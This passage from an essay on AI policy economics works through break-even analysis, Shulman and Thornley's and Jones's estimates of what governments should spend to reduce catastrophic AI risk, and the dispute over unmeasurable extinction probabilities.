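The obvious difficulty is the 0.1. When officials can't estimate a benefit, American guidance on regulation has since 2003 recommended that they turn the question round and ask how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. This is called a break-even analysis. For a rule that costs $50 million a year, it looks like this:

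| Disaster | Value of the harm | Cut in its yearly probability that covers the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property damage at SB 1047's threshold | $500 million | 10 percentage points |
| 1,000 deaths | $13 billion | 0.4 percentage points |
| One million deaths | $13 trillion | 0.0004 percentage points |

If the rule could prevent at most $500 million of damage, it would be hard to justify, because it would have to cut the probability of such an event by ten percentage points a year, and few people think the event is that likely. If the disaster might kill a million people, preventing just one in about 260,000 years would be enough to justify the rule. People who disagree about AI can still use the table to see which disagreement matters.

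The Commission could have done the same in 2021. Its upper estimate of the law's costs in 2025, including checks, was about €600 million. If high-risk systems would otherwise do €10 billion of harm in a year, the law would have to prevent 6% of it to be worth that cost, or 60% if the harm would be only €1 billion. These harm figures are illustrative, but a reader could compare them with evidence, which is impossible with "not quantifiable".

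### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley applied the standard method to the worst cases. They considered a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous AI that would cost the American government less than $400 billion over a decade. They thought these measures would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, by at least 0.1 percentage points over that decade.

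A simplified version of the calculation counts only Americans who are alive now. There are about 330 million of them, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk that everyone dies saves 330,000 lives on average. At $13 million each, those lives are worth about $4.3 trillion. That is more than ten times the cost of the programme, which would be about $1,200 per American over ten years.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately left future generations out of their analysis, although many people who worry about extinction stress how many people might live in the future. They argue that a government that gave full weight to all future generations would have to impose sacrifices its citizens would reject. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts only what citizens would pay for their own safety, and in their view even that would justify far more than governments spend now. On this view, governments would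 underspend even without the problem Andrew Leigh emphasised, that unborn people cannot demand protection, though it makes the underspending worse.

One weakness is that the $13 million figure comes from tiny risks. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is a change a hundred times larger than the 1-in-100,000 risk in the earlier example. At the same rate, each American would have to value that cut at $13,000, which is more than many families could pay. If people would pay only a quarter as much, the benefit would fall to about $1.1 trillion, which still exceeds the cost.

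### Jones's calculation

The economist Charles Jones reached a larger number in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as high, so comparable spending could be worthwhile.

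Jones then used the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's yearly GDP per person. But spending may remove only a small part of the risk, so in Jones's model the right amount depends on both the size of the risk and how effectively money reduces it. He concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year, compared with about $40 billion a year for Shulman and Thornley's whole programme.

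In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asked how much extinction risk would be worth running for much faster economic growth. The answer depends largely on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer. Under one common assumption, they would accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for growth of 10% a year. If they lose interest faster, they would accept only a small risk. Jones also found that people would accept more risk if AI let them live much longer, because both the gain and the possible loss would then be years of life.

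### The dispute over unknown probabilities

All these calculations need a probability that nobody can measure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can use records of past car accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory on which to base an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think stating a guess as a number gives it more authority than it deserves.

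In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the typical superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

Whether this eightfold gap matters depends on how much the policy costs. Suppose a measure removes a hundredth of the risk. If we count only Americans alive now, the measure is worth about $1.3 trillion by the experts' estimate and about $160 billion by the superforecasters'. A safety rule that costs $50 million a year would be worth its cost by either estimate. Spending $300 billion a year for a decade would not be, unless it removed well over a hundredth of the risk.

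That is a strong reply to the claim that officials must know the probability before they can act. Used carelessly, though, it could justify almost any measure, because anyone can say that a measure might slightly reduce the chance of extinction, including a group that wants to ban a rival's technology. Officials therefore need evidence that the measure works, which may be harder to find than agreement about the risk. Outside testing of models at least offers a clear way to find faults before release. There is a weaker case that a rule requiring only more reports from companies would reduce the risk by even a hundredth, and a rule that moves development to less careful companies could increase it.

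The same arithmetic applies to benefits that a rule delays. If a safety rule postponed a medical discovery that would have saved 1,000 people in the meantime, the loss would be $13 billion, equal to the gain from the hypothetical rule.
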